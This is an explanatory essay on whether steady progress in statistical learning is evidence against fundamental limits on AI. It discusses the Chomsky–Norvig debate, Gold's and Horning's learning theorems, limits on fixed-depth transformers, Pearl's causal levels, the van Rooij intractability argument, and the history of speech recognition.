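# Whether steady progress in statistical learning is evidence against fundamental limits on AI

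## The argument from steady gains and the reply to it

Statistical learning means fitting a model to data instead of writing a computer system's rules by hand. Search engines, speech transcription, machine translation and image recognition all came to rely on it, and their accuracy has risen over decades. Some researchers and forecasters take this record as a sign that no fundamental limit prevents further gains in artificial intelligence (AI). Others answer that a machine can keep improving at transcribing speech without coming any closer to general reasoning, the ability to solve many kinds of problems unlike those in its training data.

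The disagreement is about fundamental roadblocks, which are limits that more data, more computing power and ordinary refinement of a method cannot remove. A design that can only look two words back has such a limit, because no amount of text will let it match a verb to a subject ten words earlier. Slow hardware is not a fundamental roadblock, since faster hardware fixes it. The argument from steady gains is that continued improvement on learned tasks makes it less likely that a fundamental roadblock exists.

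### Learning and testing

A model here is a mathematical formula with adjustable numbers, and training means choosing the numbers that best fit a set of examples, the training data. In his 2011 essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, the computer scientist Peter Norvig counts even Newton's law of gravitation as a trained model, because the form of the law came first and physicists then estimated its constant from noisy experiments.

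Predicting the next word is a smaller example. Suppose a training text contains "the cat" ten times, followed six times by "sat", three times by "slept" and once by "ran". A model that only counts gives "sat" a probability of 0.6 and predicts it every time. If "the cat" appears five times in a separate test text, followed by "sat" three times, "slept" once and "purred" once, the model is wrong twice, an error rate of 40%. It also gives "purred" a probability of zero, because the word never followed "the cat" in training. Engineers fix this by smoothing, which shifts a little probability to continuations that the training text didn't contain.

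Counting can correct rules that people are sure of. Norvig checked the spelling rule "I before E except after C" against a corpus of a trillion English words. "I before E" alone gives the right order about 79% of the time. Adding the exception lowers that to 75%, because words like "science" and "society" outnumber the words the exception was meant for. But tables of counts grow fast. A word-chain model of the kind Claude Shannon proposed in the 1940s, with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, needs a quadrillion probabilities to predict each word from the previous two.

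Testing on unseen data matters because a system that had memorised its training text would score perfectly on that text and might fail everywhere else. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. It lets researchers compare systems of very different design, but only while the problems stay unseen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a check on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of 2023, correctly guessed missing answer options 57% of the time, which is hard to do without having seen the questions before.

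Today's systems descend from the word-count table. For years most speech recognisers used hidden Markov models, which find the most likely sequence of words behind a noisy signal. From about 2011 deep networks overtook the older methods in speech and then in images. These networks pass the input through many layers of adjustable numbers and form their own intermediate features. A large language model is a deep network that predicts text, as the toy model above does, but it computes its probabilities from a long stretch of preceding text instead of looking them up. Developers usually train it further on instructions and on problems whose answers they can check. The systems have also grown in scale. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI to put the raw computation behind GPT-4 at 3,000 to 10,000 times that behind GPT-2, released four years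 earlier.

### Three premises

Spelled out, the argument has three premises.

1. Scores in retrieval (finding documents), speech recognition, translation and image understanding have risen steadily.
2. These tasks draw on the ability that, according to the critics, a roadblock blocks.
3. If the roadblock were real, the rise would probably have stalled.

The conclusion is that the roadblock is less probable than it was before the gains came in.

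An invented case shows how the premises work together. Suppose that one spoken sentence in ten can be transcribed correctly only by someone who understands it, and that learned models cannot understand anything. The share of sentences with errors should then fall towards 10% and stay there, however much data engineers add. If it drops to 8% and then to 5%, either the models have some understanding or those sentences never required it. Premise 2 is meant to rule out the second possibility, and most of the dispute is about whether it can.

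The argument supports only the modest conclusion that a roadblock is less likely than it seemed. Someone who lowers their probability of a roadblock from 60% to 40% has accepted the whole argument and may still consider one a serious possibility. The three premises don't support the much stronger claim that no roadblock exists, because a curve that has risen until now may still flatten later.

Advocates don't always distinguish the two. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes that sceptics of deep learning have been "quickly proven wrong" year after year, and concludes that one should never bet against it. Yet he concedes in the same essay that developers are running out of internet text, and that without new methods progress would plateau, meaning that scores would stop improving despite continued work. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, is more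 careful. He describes "a smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive capabilities, calls its continuation "not certain", and bases his expectation on a record of about ten years. Amodei heads Anthropic, which sells such systems. His claim also covers only the cognitive skills that he and his colleagues "are able to measure", so the curve would not show a roadblock in an ability for which nobody has a good test.

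The long record of gains in speech and translation is better evidence about statistical learning as a whole, including people's ability to replace designs that stop improving, than about any single design. *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, collects arguments that current methods will fall short, and counts as current only techniques that need no "qualitatively new ideas". That record spans several changes of method that arguably did need such ideas. A critic who said in 1990 that word counts would stop yielding gains could have been right even as scores kept rising, because engineers moved to another model class (the set of all models that one design can express).

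### Two strengths of the reply

The weaker form of the reply denies premise 2. It holds that the gains are neutral evidence because they concern something other than general reasoning, and so leave the probability of a roadblock unchanged. BloombergQuint's 2018 column *Artificial Intelligence Research Might Have Hit a Wall* reports a version of this reply from the psychologist Gary Marcus, about these same tasks. Marcus held that the algorithms of the day worked only on a narrow range of problems, those with a well-defined, unchanging goal and huge amounts of training data, such as translating text, recognising speech and identifying faces. The history of testing gives him some support. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers first built predictive benchmarks to move away from broad claims about general intelligence and towards narrow learning problems. Drawing general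 conclusions from the scores goes against that purpose and requires additional evidence.

If the evidence is neutral on fundamental limits, it does not support the critics either, and some of them accept this. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that no machine will ever achieve general intelligence, but grants that audits exposing flaws in benchmarks only weaken the empirical case for general intelligence and are not empirical evidence that it is impossible. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further than the evidence allows. It names six problems, including continual learning, generalisation and reliability, and claims that large language models have made no progress on any of them. This is hard to believe for reliability at least. Amodei reports that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand over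 almost all their coding to AI, which would be strange if the systems were as unreliable as they were three years earlier.

In the stronger form of the reply, the critic disputes premise 3. The critic argues that we should expect a long run of gains even if a roadblock lies ahead, so the gains are consistent with one. One reason is that people see the easy parts of a hard problem first. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* lists self-driving cars, curing cancer and general intelligence among the problems whose full size becomes visible only after people have solved some of the subtasks, so the known work grows almost as fast as the field completes it. Critics use the term "first-step fallacy" for treating early success as a known fraction of the whole task.

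The choice of tasks is another reason. In MIT's *Brains, Minds and Machines Keynote Panel* in 2011, Patrick Winston, who had long directed MIT's AI laboratory, complained that since the 1980s the field had organised its conferences and jobs around mechanisms such as neural networks. Researchers then tend, he said, to work on "problems that the mechanisms can actually deal with". If people choose tasks because the method suits them, scores on those tasks would be expected to rise whether or not there is a roadblock elsewhere.

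The stronger reply, though, describes a roadblock that is compatible with gains at every level reached so far and at the next, so it rules out no outcome until its defenders say where the gains should end. Neither form of the reply makes the gains evidence *for* a roadblock. They would be evidence for one only if steady gains were more probable with a roadblock than without one, which is a much odder claim.

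### Chomsky and Norvig on success

The clearest early dispute over the value of these successes came from the same MIT panel in May 2011. Cass (2011) reported in *Unthinking Machines* that several founders of AI and cognitive science harshly criticised the field for its lack of progress. The moderator, psychologist Steven Pinker, asked the linguist Noam Chomsky about the turn towards probabilities learned from large amounts of data.

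In his answer, which Language Log's *Keynote Panel* gives verbatim, Chomsky acknowledged some successes in work that combines statistics with known properties of language. His example was finding word boundaries in running speech. In 1955 he had suggested that boundaries fall where the next sound becomes hard to predict. Charles Yang later showed that in English this method mostly finds syllables, and that it works much better with the added constraint that each word has a single peak of stress.

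Chomsky said the rest of the statistical work succeeds only under a notion of success that is new in the history of science, one that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". He imagined someone filming swarms of bees and running statistics on the tapes. The analysis would predict the next swarm better than bee scientists can, but they wouldn't care, because they aren't trying to make that kind of prediction.

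Norvig replied that science and engineering advance together. He argued that a system that works well in practice has got something right, so its success is "evidence (but not proof)" that the model behind it is also good science. By his count in 2011, all the major search engines and speech recognisers were trained and probabilistic, and statistical systems were the best at machine translation for every language pair except Japanese–English, where a hybrid roughly tied. He also denied that accurate description was a new aim for science. Going through current issues of *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel prizes, he judged every item to be more about modelling the world accurately than about insight, though he admitted that he might be biased. He conceded Chomsky's point that Markov chains, the word-chain models of Shannon's type, cannot capture all of English.

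Chomsky and Norvig were arguing about the science of language, not forecasting AI. Chomsky asked whether a good predictor explains anything, and Norvig claimed that a good predictor probably captures something true about how language works. Chomsky said that more videotape and more statistics would make the approximation "better and better", so he took steady gains for granted and thought them irrelevant. Later gains therefore can't refute him, and no one can cite him as having predicted a plateau. A forecaster could agree with Chomsky about what counts as explanation and still expect machines to transcribe, translate and answer questions better every year.

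Two other linguists addressed this question more directly. Barbara Partee, on the same panel, was fairly sure that the most successful search engines did no formal analysis of meaning at all, and thought that machines which really used semantics were "probably still far in the future". If she was right about the engines, gains in retrieval were little evidence of understanding, which is the weaker reply applied to a particular task. Martin Kay had gone further in a 2005 speech, quoted in Language Log's *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky*. He argued that when a system resolves an ambiguity by statistics, the statistics stand in for knowledge of the world that nobody has managed to model, and that one should have "only the most limited expectations" of the substitute. This is a claim about limits, but Kay was describing statistics over words very close together in a sentence, and it is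 not obvious that his warning applies to models that take in whole documents.

### Karnofsky's forecast of 2016

Karnofsky (2016) gives a version of the argument that is openly a forecast in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He put the probability of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more, defining it as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He called this figure moderately robust and was highly confident that the probability was at least 1%.

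Karnofsky based part of his case on recent progress. On ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, the best team's top-5 error (the share of images for which the correct label is not among the system's five guesses) fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. On Switchboard, a benchmark of recorded speech, transcription error fell from about 24% to about 16% when deep networks arrived in 2011, and to about 8% by 2015. The ImageNet gains weren't especially smooth. The first deep network to win cut the error by 9.4 percentage points in 2012, when around 3 was normal for a year. Karnofsky was impressed by the breadth of the progress, since one fairly simple method was working across many domains. He took this as some evidence that a few general advances might be enough where others expected a long series of specialised ones.

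Besides extending the curves, he drew on the work of six early-career researchers, who listed "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do but machines could not, and discussed possible ways to solve them. They found no clear need for large numbers of major breakthroughs or for decades of trial and error, and thought that continued improvement of deep learning might solve many of the problems. They warned that unsupervised learning, or learning from data without labels, might prove very hard and slow the field dramatically. Large language models have since learned mostly from unlabelled text, so that worry now looks misplaced.

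This is a better argument than the trend alone because Karnofsky looked for the roadblock and said what would have counted against his forecast. He writes that a longer and more varied list of problems, or gloomier estimates from his advisers, could have led him to a much lower probability. But his search is hard to check. The list was not public when he wrote, much of his view rested on undocumented conversations, and he says his main technical advisers were friends, relatively junior, and not a representative sample. One of them was Dario Amodei, so the 2026 essay comes from the same small group and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

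## Kinds of fundamental roadblock and which have been proved

Karnofsky's advisers listed kinds of reasoning that machines could not do in 2016. The list describes the state of the field, and machines might be able to do everything on it after another ten years of work. Some critics make the stronger claim that certain abilities will stay out of reach for a reason that can be given in advance. A few have offered mathematical proofs, which are mostly sound but usually prove much less than people cite them for.

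People use "fundamental limit" for at least five different claims, and each would leave a different trace in test scores.

| Claim | What it forbids | Trace in test scores |
|---|---|---|
| No machine can do it | Any program with the ability, however people build it | Nothing visible on a finite benchmark |
| This model class cannot do it | Any setting of the model's numbers that gives right answers throughout | A plateau, early or late depending on how many test questions fall outside the class |
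| Learning it from data is infeasible | Finding the right setting from any amount of data that people could collect | A late plateau, after the data has covered the common cases |
| The method lacks an ingredient | Success on tasks that need the ingredient | An early plateau on those tasks and normal gains elsewhere |
| The cost grows too fast | Success on large or hard problems at an affordable price | Scores that keep rising while each step costs several times the last |

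In 1936 Alan Turing proved the best-known limit on all machines, that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory*, sorts sceptics' arguments by the type of limit they invoke, and places the physicist Roger Penrose among those who say that no ordinary computer can match human thought. Penrose starts from Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He argues that mathematicians can nevertheless see that such statements are true. Gödel's theorem is proved, but Penrose's conclusion about people also requires that mathematicians reason consistently and know that they do, which nobody has established. Even a correct claim of this type would not limit scores on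 a benchmark, because a benchmark has finitely many questions, and for any finite list some program prints all the right answers. The limit would appear only in new problems that each new system kept failing to solve.

Claims about a missing ingredient are much more common. AI Impacts lists several abilities that critics have called both necessary for human-level AI and out of reach of current methods: causal models, common sense, abstract rules, the recombination of known parts, and the transfer of lessons from one task to another. Such a claim would be wrong if the ability isn't necessary or if current methods can produce it.

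In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) proposes 23 constraints drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. He argues that no single advance in design and no amount of scaling can satisfy them all, because none reduces to another. This conclusion doesn't follow as directly as he suggests, since two abilities can need separate descriptions and still come out of a single training process, just as natural selection produced both eyes and immune systems. But unlike most arguments of this type, his comes with five predictions, each with a named family of benchmarks and a result that would count against it.

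Guerzhoy thinks that many claims about ingredients are really claims about learning. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate a very wide range of functions, so presumably some network could contain a model of the world. A critic who says that networks have no such model must therefore mean that training on text will not find one, and whether training finds something is usually an open empirical question.

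Running time is another kind of limit. A method whose running time grows with the square of the problem's size needs 10,000 steps at size 100, while one whose time doubles with every added unit needs about 10³⁰. The philosopher Jerry Fodor worried that thought might be like the second method, because one new event could in principle bear on any of a person's beliefs, and checking them all would take too long. Guerzhoy classes this as a claim that human-level thought *may* be intractable, since nobody supposes that people solve the problem exactly. If people rely on approximations, machines might be able to do the same.

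Rising cost is easy to miss in a chart of scores. Suppose that each halving of the error rate takes ten times as much computing. Going from 8% to 1% takes three halvings, and so a thousand times as much computing. If budgets grow tenfold a year, the chart shows the error rate halving every year, but it doesn't show the rising cost unless it also plots spending.

Other critics make claims about a system's inner features rather than its performance. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, and on one reading this would apply even to a system that answered every question correctly. AI Impacts leaves such claims out of its list. They may be true, but gains in test scores are not evidence for or against them.

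### A chain with a fixed memory

The clearest limit on a class of models concerns the word chains that Shannon proposed. Chomsky argued in 1957 that these chains cannot capture English, and Norvig goes through his main example. English requires "I never ever fiddle" but "she never ever fiddles", however many times the speaker repeats "ever". A chain that chooses each word from the two before it would choose the verb from "never ever" in both sentences, so it could not reliably match the verb to the subject.

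1. After "I never ever ever", the chain must choose between "fiddle" and "fiddles". The two words it can use are "ever ever".
2. After "she never ever ever", the two words are again "ever ever". The subject lies outside the chain's memory in both sentences.
3. The chain has a single row of probabilities for what follows "ever ever". Say the row gives "fiddle" 0.6 and "fiddles" 0.4. The chain is then wrong 40% of the time after "I" and 60% of the time after "she". If the two subjects are equally common, it gets half the verbs wrong, and no other pair of numbers does better.
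4. A longer memory helps only until the speaker adds more words. A chain that looks back *k* words loses the subject once the sentence contains *k* − 1 copies of "ever". The chain's designer has to fix *k*, and English puts no maximum on the number of copies.

More text doesn't help, because it only makes the numbers in that one row more accurate. A chain that looked back ten words instead of two would need 10⁵⁵ probabilities for a vocabulary of 100,000 words, far more than any text could supply estimates for. Guerzhoy points out that such a chain also cannot add two whole numbers of arbitrary length, for much the same reason.

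The failure would be hard to spot in ordinary writing. If one verb in fifty is too far from its subject and the chain gets half of those wrong, the limit causes errors on 1% of all verbs. Scores would climb for years and then stop just short of perfect. Someone looking at the curve could easily attribute the last percent to noisy data.

A small design change removes the problem by giving the model a hidden state that it carries from word to word. "I" sets the state to A, "she" sets it to B, and "never" and "ever" leave it unchanged. The model then produces "fiddle" in state A and "fiddles" in state B, so two states are enough for any number of repetitions. The model is still probabilistic, and engineers can still train it on text. It fails on harder constructions, such as clauses nested to any depth, for which Norvig recommends probabilistic context-free grammars. These consist of rules such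 as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase", each with a probability. The rules build a tree over the sentence, in which a subject and its verb can be close even when they are far apart in the text.

Norvig therefore concedes Chomsky's point only for Markov chains, not for all probabilistic models. His reason is that any model with strict rules can be rewritten as a probabilistic one that uses only the probabilities 0 and 1, so probabilistic models can express everything strict ones can. Critics can object that probabilistic models express too much, but not that they express too little. Chomsky himself was more careful than some who cite him. In a footnote, he did not rule out a useful statistical model, and wrote only that every proposal he knew of had obvious flaws.

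### Gold's theorem and Horning's answer

A model class may contain the right model even though no learner can find it. The computer scientist E. Mark Gold proved a result of this sort in 1967. His learner receives grammatical sentences one at a time and guesses a grammar after each. Nobody tells it that a sentence is ungrammatical. It succeeds if it settles permanently on a correct grammar after finitely many sentences. Gold required it to succeed for every language in a given family, whatever order the sentences arrive in.

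Gold proved that no learner can identify every language in a family from example sentences alone if the family contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one. The families that linguists use to describe grammar meet this condition. A smaller family built from the word "ha" shows how the argument works. Its first language contains only "ha", its second contains "ha" and "ha ha", and so on, and one further language allows any number of repetitions. A teacher says "ha" until the learner names the first language, which it must eventually do or it would fail when that language is the right answer. The teacher then adds "ha ha" and repeats both sentences until the learner names the second language, then adds "ha ha ha", continuing this way forever. The learner never settles on an answer, so it fails to identify the unlimited language, even though the teacher eventually gives every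 sentence in it.

Many people concluded that children cannot learn grammar from examples and must be born with most of it. Norvig reads Chomsky as making this argument, among others, and answers it with a 1969 result by James Horning. Horning assumed that sentences arrive at random, with frequencies set by a probabilistic context-free grammar. Under that assumption, a sentence's absence is evidence that it isn't in the language. If "ha ha ha" made up 1% of the language, the chance of hearing a thousand sentences without it would be about 1 in 23,000, so a learner who never hears it can reasonably rule it out. Horning proved that a learner who initially favours simpler grammars and weighs them against the sample will settle on a correct one with probability one.

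Horning's procedure works through the possible grammars one after another, which would take impractically long for anything like English. He showed that learning is possible in principle, but left open how much computation it needs. Gold showed that learners need something besides correct sentences, whether the frequencies of sentences or a narrower choice of grammars. Norvig therefore goes a little too far when he says that Gold's theorem has nothing to do with learning a natural language. But the theorem doesn't support the conclusion that the extra help has to be innate knowledge of language.

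Chomsky also argued less formally, in a passage Norvig quotes, that a child can't seriously be learning the values of 10⁹ parameters in a childhood of about 10⁸ seconds. Norvig replies that nobody proposes learning them one at a time, because a training procedure can set many of them together and adjust the rest as examples come in. Today's huge networks, which have far more than 10⁹ parameters, are trained this way. They also train on far more text than any child hears. This raises the question of how efficiently they learn, but that question concerns the amount of data, which Gold's theorem doesn't address.

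### Transformers of fixed depth

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer passes its text through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position can gather information from all earlier positions at once, which makes training fast. Because the number of layers is fixed, the network goes through the same number of consecutive steps before each output word, however hard the problem is.

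The shell game shows where this is a problem. A ball starts under one of five cups, and the player must work out where it ends up after a list of swaps ("second and fourth, first and second"). A person follows the swaps in order, so a longer list takes more time. A network with fifty layers has to process even a list of ten thousand swaps in fifty rounds. Many swaps can be combined in parallel, but the known methods need more rounds as the list grows.

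William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this precise in 2023. They considered transformers with a fixed number of layers, whose calculations use a number of digits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They proved that such a network can solve only problems that threshold circuits of constant depth can also solve. Each gate in a threshold circuit switches on if enough of its inputs are on. Most complexity theorists believe that constant-depth threshold circuits cannot play the shell game for lists of every length, but no one has proved it, so the limit depends on a conjecture.

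It also applies only to a network that must answer at once. If the same network can write down the ball's position after each swap and read its own notes, each new position is easy to work out from the last one and the next swap, and the number of consecutive steps grows with the length of the list. In a second paper, Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds, under some further assumptions about the design. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the length, the network can solve every problem that a machine with a fixed number of hidden states can, including the shell game. If it grows as some fixed power of the length, the network can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in such a time, the class known as P.

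These results show what a model could do with some setting of its parameters, but training may not find that setting. Long chains of steps are also prone to error. A system that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes a thousand steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. The steps also cost money, so part of what was a limit on the model class is now an expense.

On a benchmark of short puzzles the original limit would be invisible, because a large enough network can handle any fixed length. This is also why the limit doesn't contradict the theorem that large networks can approximate almost anything. That theorem lets the network grow while the input's size stays fixed, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal fix the network and let the input grow. To see the limit, a tester has to make the puzzles longer and compare answers given at once with answers worked out in writing. (Researchers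 have proved a related limit for search engines that represent each document by one list of numbers of fixed length.)

### Pearl's three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl argues that most machine learning answers the wrong type of question. He distinguishes three levels of question. Association questions concern what one thing suggests about another, such as how likely rain is when people carry umbrellas. Intervention questions concern what would happen if someone acted, for example by handing out umbrellas. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

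Observation alone can show that two things are associated without showing what happens when someone intervenes on one of them. Suppose a warning light in a factory is on exactly when a pump is running, and each is on half the time. The light's circuit might power the pump, or the running pump might switch on the light. Both explanations predict the same records, so a million more records would not help anyone choose between them. But if an engineer turns the light on by hand, the pump always starts under the first explanation and still runs only half the time under the second.

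Experiments don't answer every counterfactual question either. Suppose that in a large randomised trial, half the patients who take the drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and stop everyone else from recovering. The trial's results would be the same in both cases. But a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it in the first case, but not in the second.

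Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard later proved that for almost all causal systems, in a precise mathematical sense, complete data from one level leaves questions at the next level open. No learner of any design, including a person, can therefore work out the effects of actions from passive observation without further assumptions. Anyone who already knows part of the causal structure can often calculate the rest, and much of Pearl's work develops methods for doing this.

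A system that can act, however, can test the two stories. If the engineer turns the light on ten times at random moments and the pump starts every time, the chance of that result under the second story is only one in 1,024. Programs that learn by playing games or running code make such interventions constantly, but only within the small world they can act on.

Reading also helps. A language model learns passively, by predicting text that other people wrote, but much of that text reports experiments, repairs and accidents. The sentence "I switched the light on by hand and the pump stayed off" is an observation for the model, but it also reports the result of an intervention. The model's data about pumps is therefore not purely associational, even though the model never touched one. Reading doesn't remove the barrier for questions that nobody has tested or explained. To answer those, a system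 would need an experiment of its own or an assumption from somewhere else. Guerzhoy reads Pearl's argument as a claim about what networks can learn from their data, since Pearl doesn't argue that a network couldn't hold a causal model.

If the barrier were affecting scores, we would expect models to do well on questions whose answers people have written about and poorly on new causal questions about systems they can only observe. An average over both kinds of question would hide the difference.

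### The claim that learning human-like intelligence is intractable

None of these results is about intelligence as a whole. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), is the most ambitious attempt at one that is. They grant that thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person could exist, but they claim that no one can find it by machine learning in any feasible time.

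They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many clean examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them, and she may use any learning method, including ones that no one has invented yet. Her program must fit in a memory of size *K*. The bar is very low. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the set of those that a person might show in situation *s*. The program *A* only has to satisfy

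Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*),

where *n* measures how complicated the situations can be. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people would show ten of them, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program must do slightly better than 1%. The margin *ε*(*n*) may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*. The engineer doesn't even have to succeed reliably, as long as her chance of success is not negligible in the same sense. Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning.

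They prove that it is intractable by a reduction, which means showing that a fast solution would also give a fast solution to a problem already known to be hard. That problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to tell which of these is true. Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that no fast method can do this reliably, assuming the usual conjectures about hard problems.

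Suppose someone had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could run it on the labelled strings, with the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", and test the program it returns on fresh strings. They could repeat this several times and keep the best program. The method has to return something better than chance if a perfect short program exists, and cannot do so if none exists. The test scores would therefore show which case holds, which would quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the learning method cannot exist.

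They conclude from this that any AI people build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", wrong in a huge number of situations however impressive it seems. They extend the conclusion to single capacities such as language and reasoning, because people also use these in an unlimited range of situations. They don't see steady gains as a problem for their argument. In their view, systems that look human-like in lax tests stop looking so in rigorous ones, and anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it hard enough.

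Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, points out that the distribution of examples changes meaning during the argument. The examples are defined as human behaviour, but the proof uses whatever strings and labels the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies. A method might learn very well from human behaviour and fail on these strings, in which case the reduction does not work. In their appendix, van Rooij and colleagues require the method to work for any distribution. The proof then goes through, but it establishes only that no fast method can learn arbitrary functions, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

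Guerzhoy points out that every step of the proof still works if human-like intelligence is replaced with "recognising the images in ImageNet". The proof would then show that no one can feasibly learn to classify those images, yet deep networks did. They could because photographs have regularities that random strings lack. Neighbouring points tend to have similar colours, edges join into shapes, and a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left of the picture. Some networks have a design that suits such regularities. This *inductive bias* makes them quick to train on images but would be useless on scrambled data. Human behaviour has regularities as well. Predicting someone's chess moves, for instance, requires the rules of chess, which exclude nearly every move one could write down.

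Van Rooij and colleagues stress that their conditions are easier than real life, and that the real problem can therefore only be harder. Clean data and a free choice of method do make the problem easier. But replacing human behaviour with arbitrary functions makes it harder than the real one, and the whole proof depends on that replacement.

A better reply would be that human behaviour really is close to arbitrary, because a person with pen and paper can carry out any procedure. Guerzhoy doubts that this reply works. If the data includes what people write down along the way, learning probably becomes much easier, as it does for the transformer in the shell game. If the data leaves those steps out, the task may become impossible for reasons that have nothing to do with the learner's intelligence. For example, no learner can predict the output of a perfect cipher without the secret key. To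 rescue the theorem, someone would have to find an important part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. That would take a mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has. Guerzhoy claims only that it is still an open question whether learning such behaviour is feasible.

The low bar causes a further difficulty, because Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail even this minimal standard. To fail it, a system would have to be no better than chance at choosing things a person might do. Continuing a text is something people do, and even a table of word counts does it better than chance. The table will follow "the cat" with "sat", while a word picked at random from the vocabulary would almost always be one that no one would use. This doesn't strictly contradict the theorem, which concerns what happens as situations become more and more complicated, but it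 shows how far the theorem is from describing any particular system that people test.

In the 2026 paper, Guerzhoy also argues, more speculatively, that if physical processes on Earth produced creatures that speak, and producing such creatures is intractable, then either the standard conjectures about hard problems are false or something exponentially unlikely happened. This inference is too quick, because a hardness result describes how the required computation grows across an infinite family of problems, and evolution had to solve only one of them. Engineers also need to solve only one, so for the same reason the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues does not establish their forecast.

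### Limits of a method and limits of the field

The success on ImageNet didn't refute any theorem, and no experiment could have, because a theorem states only what follows from its assumptions. Hirahara's result about arbitrary programs still holds. But an experiment can show that a theorem's assumptions fail for the systems and data that people actually use. Chomsky's chain has no hidden state, Gold's learner gets its examples from an adversary, and the transformer in Merrill and Sabharwal's first paper has to answer without writing out intermediate steps. When a system does well where a theorem seemed to rule it out, it makes sense to look for the assumption that doesn't hold.

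Researchers who get around a limit by changing the method may be removing a roadblock or conceding that it existed, depending on what the critic claimed. A critic who said that word chains cannot handle agreement was right, and engineers who added a hidden state conceded the point. A critic who said on the same grounds that no statistical model can handle agreement was wrong, because the new model is also statistical. The theorem supports only the first critic's claim, although the two critics might have used almost the same words.

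Letting a network write out intermediate steps is harder to classify. The network keeps its layers and still predicts one word after another, so by most standards this is an ordinary refinement, and the limit on fixed depth was never a fundamental roadblock for language models. A strict critic could answer that a network that writes out its steps is a new machine. Pearl would have a better case for claiming a concession, because he said that passive data was not enough, and a system that runs experiments has what he said was missing.

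Both sides can abuse the distinction. Defenders of the field can broaden "statistical learning" to include whatever works next, so that no failure of a particular method ever counts against them. Critics can limit "current methods" to what exists today and credit every later success to a new idea. AI Impacts says it has not defined "current methods" precisely. For the test to be fair, both sides must agree beforehand which changes would count as refinement, because once the results are in, each side will know which answer supports its position.

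The limits that matter most to the argument from steady gains are those that would hold under every method. The field can keep improving despite a limit on one design, such as the word chain, though whether a new paradigm is near is a forecasting question. A limit on the whole field would have to cover all learning methods and the actual tasks, including their regularities. The causal theorem meets the first condition, but only for learners without experiments or outside knowledge. The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues was meant to meet both, but at the step Guerzhoy identified, it stops describing the actual task. Such a limit could still exist, since it could be very hard to prove when no one can define the ability in question. Guerzhoy expects that if a machine ever reaches human level in language, someone will demonstrate it before anyone proves that it was possible.

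## Progress in speech recognition and information retrieval

Speech recognition and document retrieval are good fields for checking the first premise, that scores have risen steadily, because researchers in both have run shared tests since the early 1990s. Scores in both fields are far higher now, but they did not rise steadily. Speech recognition improved quickly in the late 1990s and again in the mid-2010s, with slower progress in between. Retrieval on the standard academic collections hardly improved from 1998 to 2008.

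### Word error rate and Pierce's letter

Researchers score a transcript by its word error rate. They line it up with a correct transcript in the way that needs the fewest corrections, then count the substitutions *S* (wrong words), the deletions *D* (missing words) and the insertions *I* (extra words). If the correct transcript has *N* words,

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*.

Suppose a speaker says "she put the keys on the kitchen table" and the system transcribes it as "she put keys on the chicken table top". The system has deleted the first "the", substituted "chicken" for "kitchen" and inserted "top". Three errors in eight spoken words give a word error rate of 37.5%. Every word counts equally, so dropping "not" raises the error rate as much as dropping "the".

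In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, published a two-page letter, "Whither Speech Recognition?", in which he doubted that speech recognition research would lead anywhere. Furui (2015), in an article also titled *Whither Speech Recognition?*, summarises his reasoning. Pierce argued that people hear very little of what others say to them and fill in the rest from memory. On a noisy train, a native speaker of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner can't. He concluded that a machine could transcribe speech in general only if it had intelligence and a knowledge of language comparable to a native speaker's. Bell Labs stopped its speech research and resumed it only several years later.

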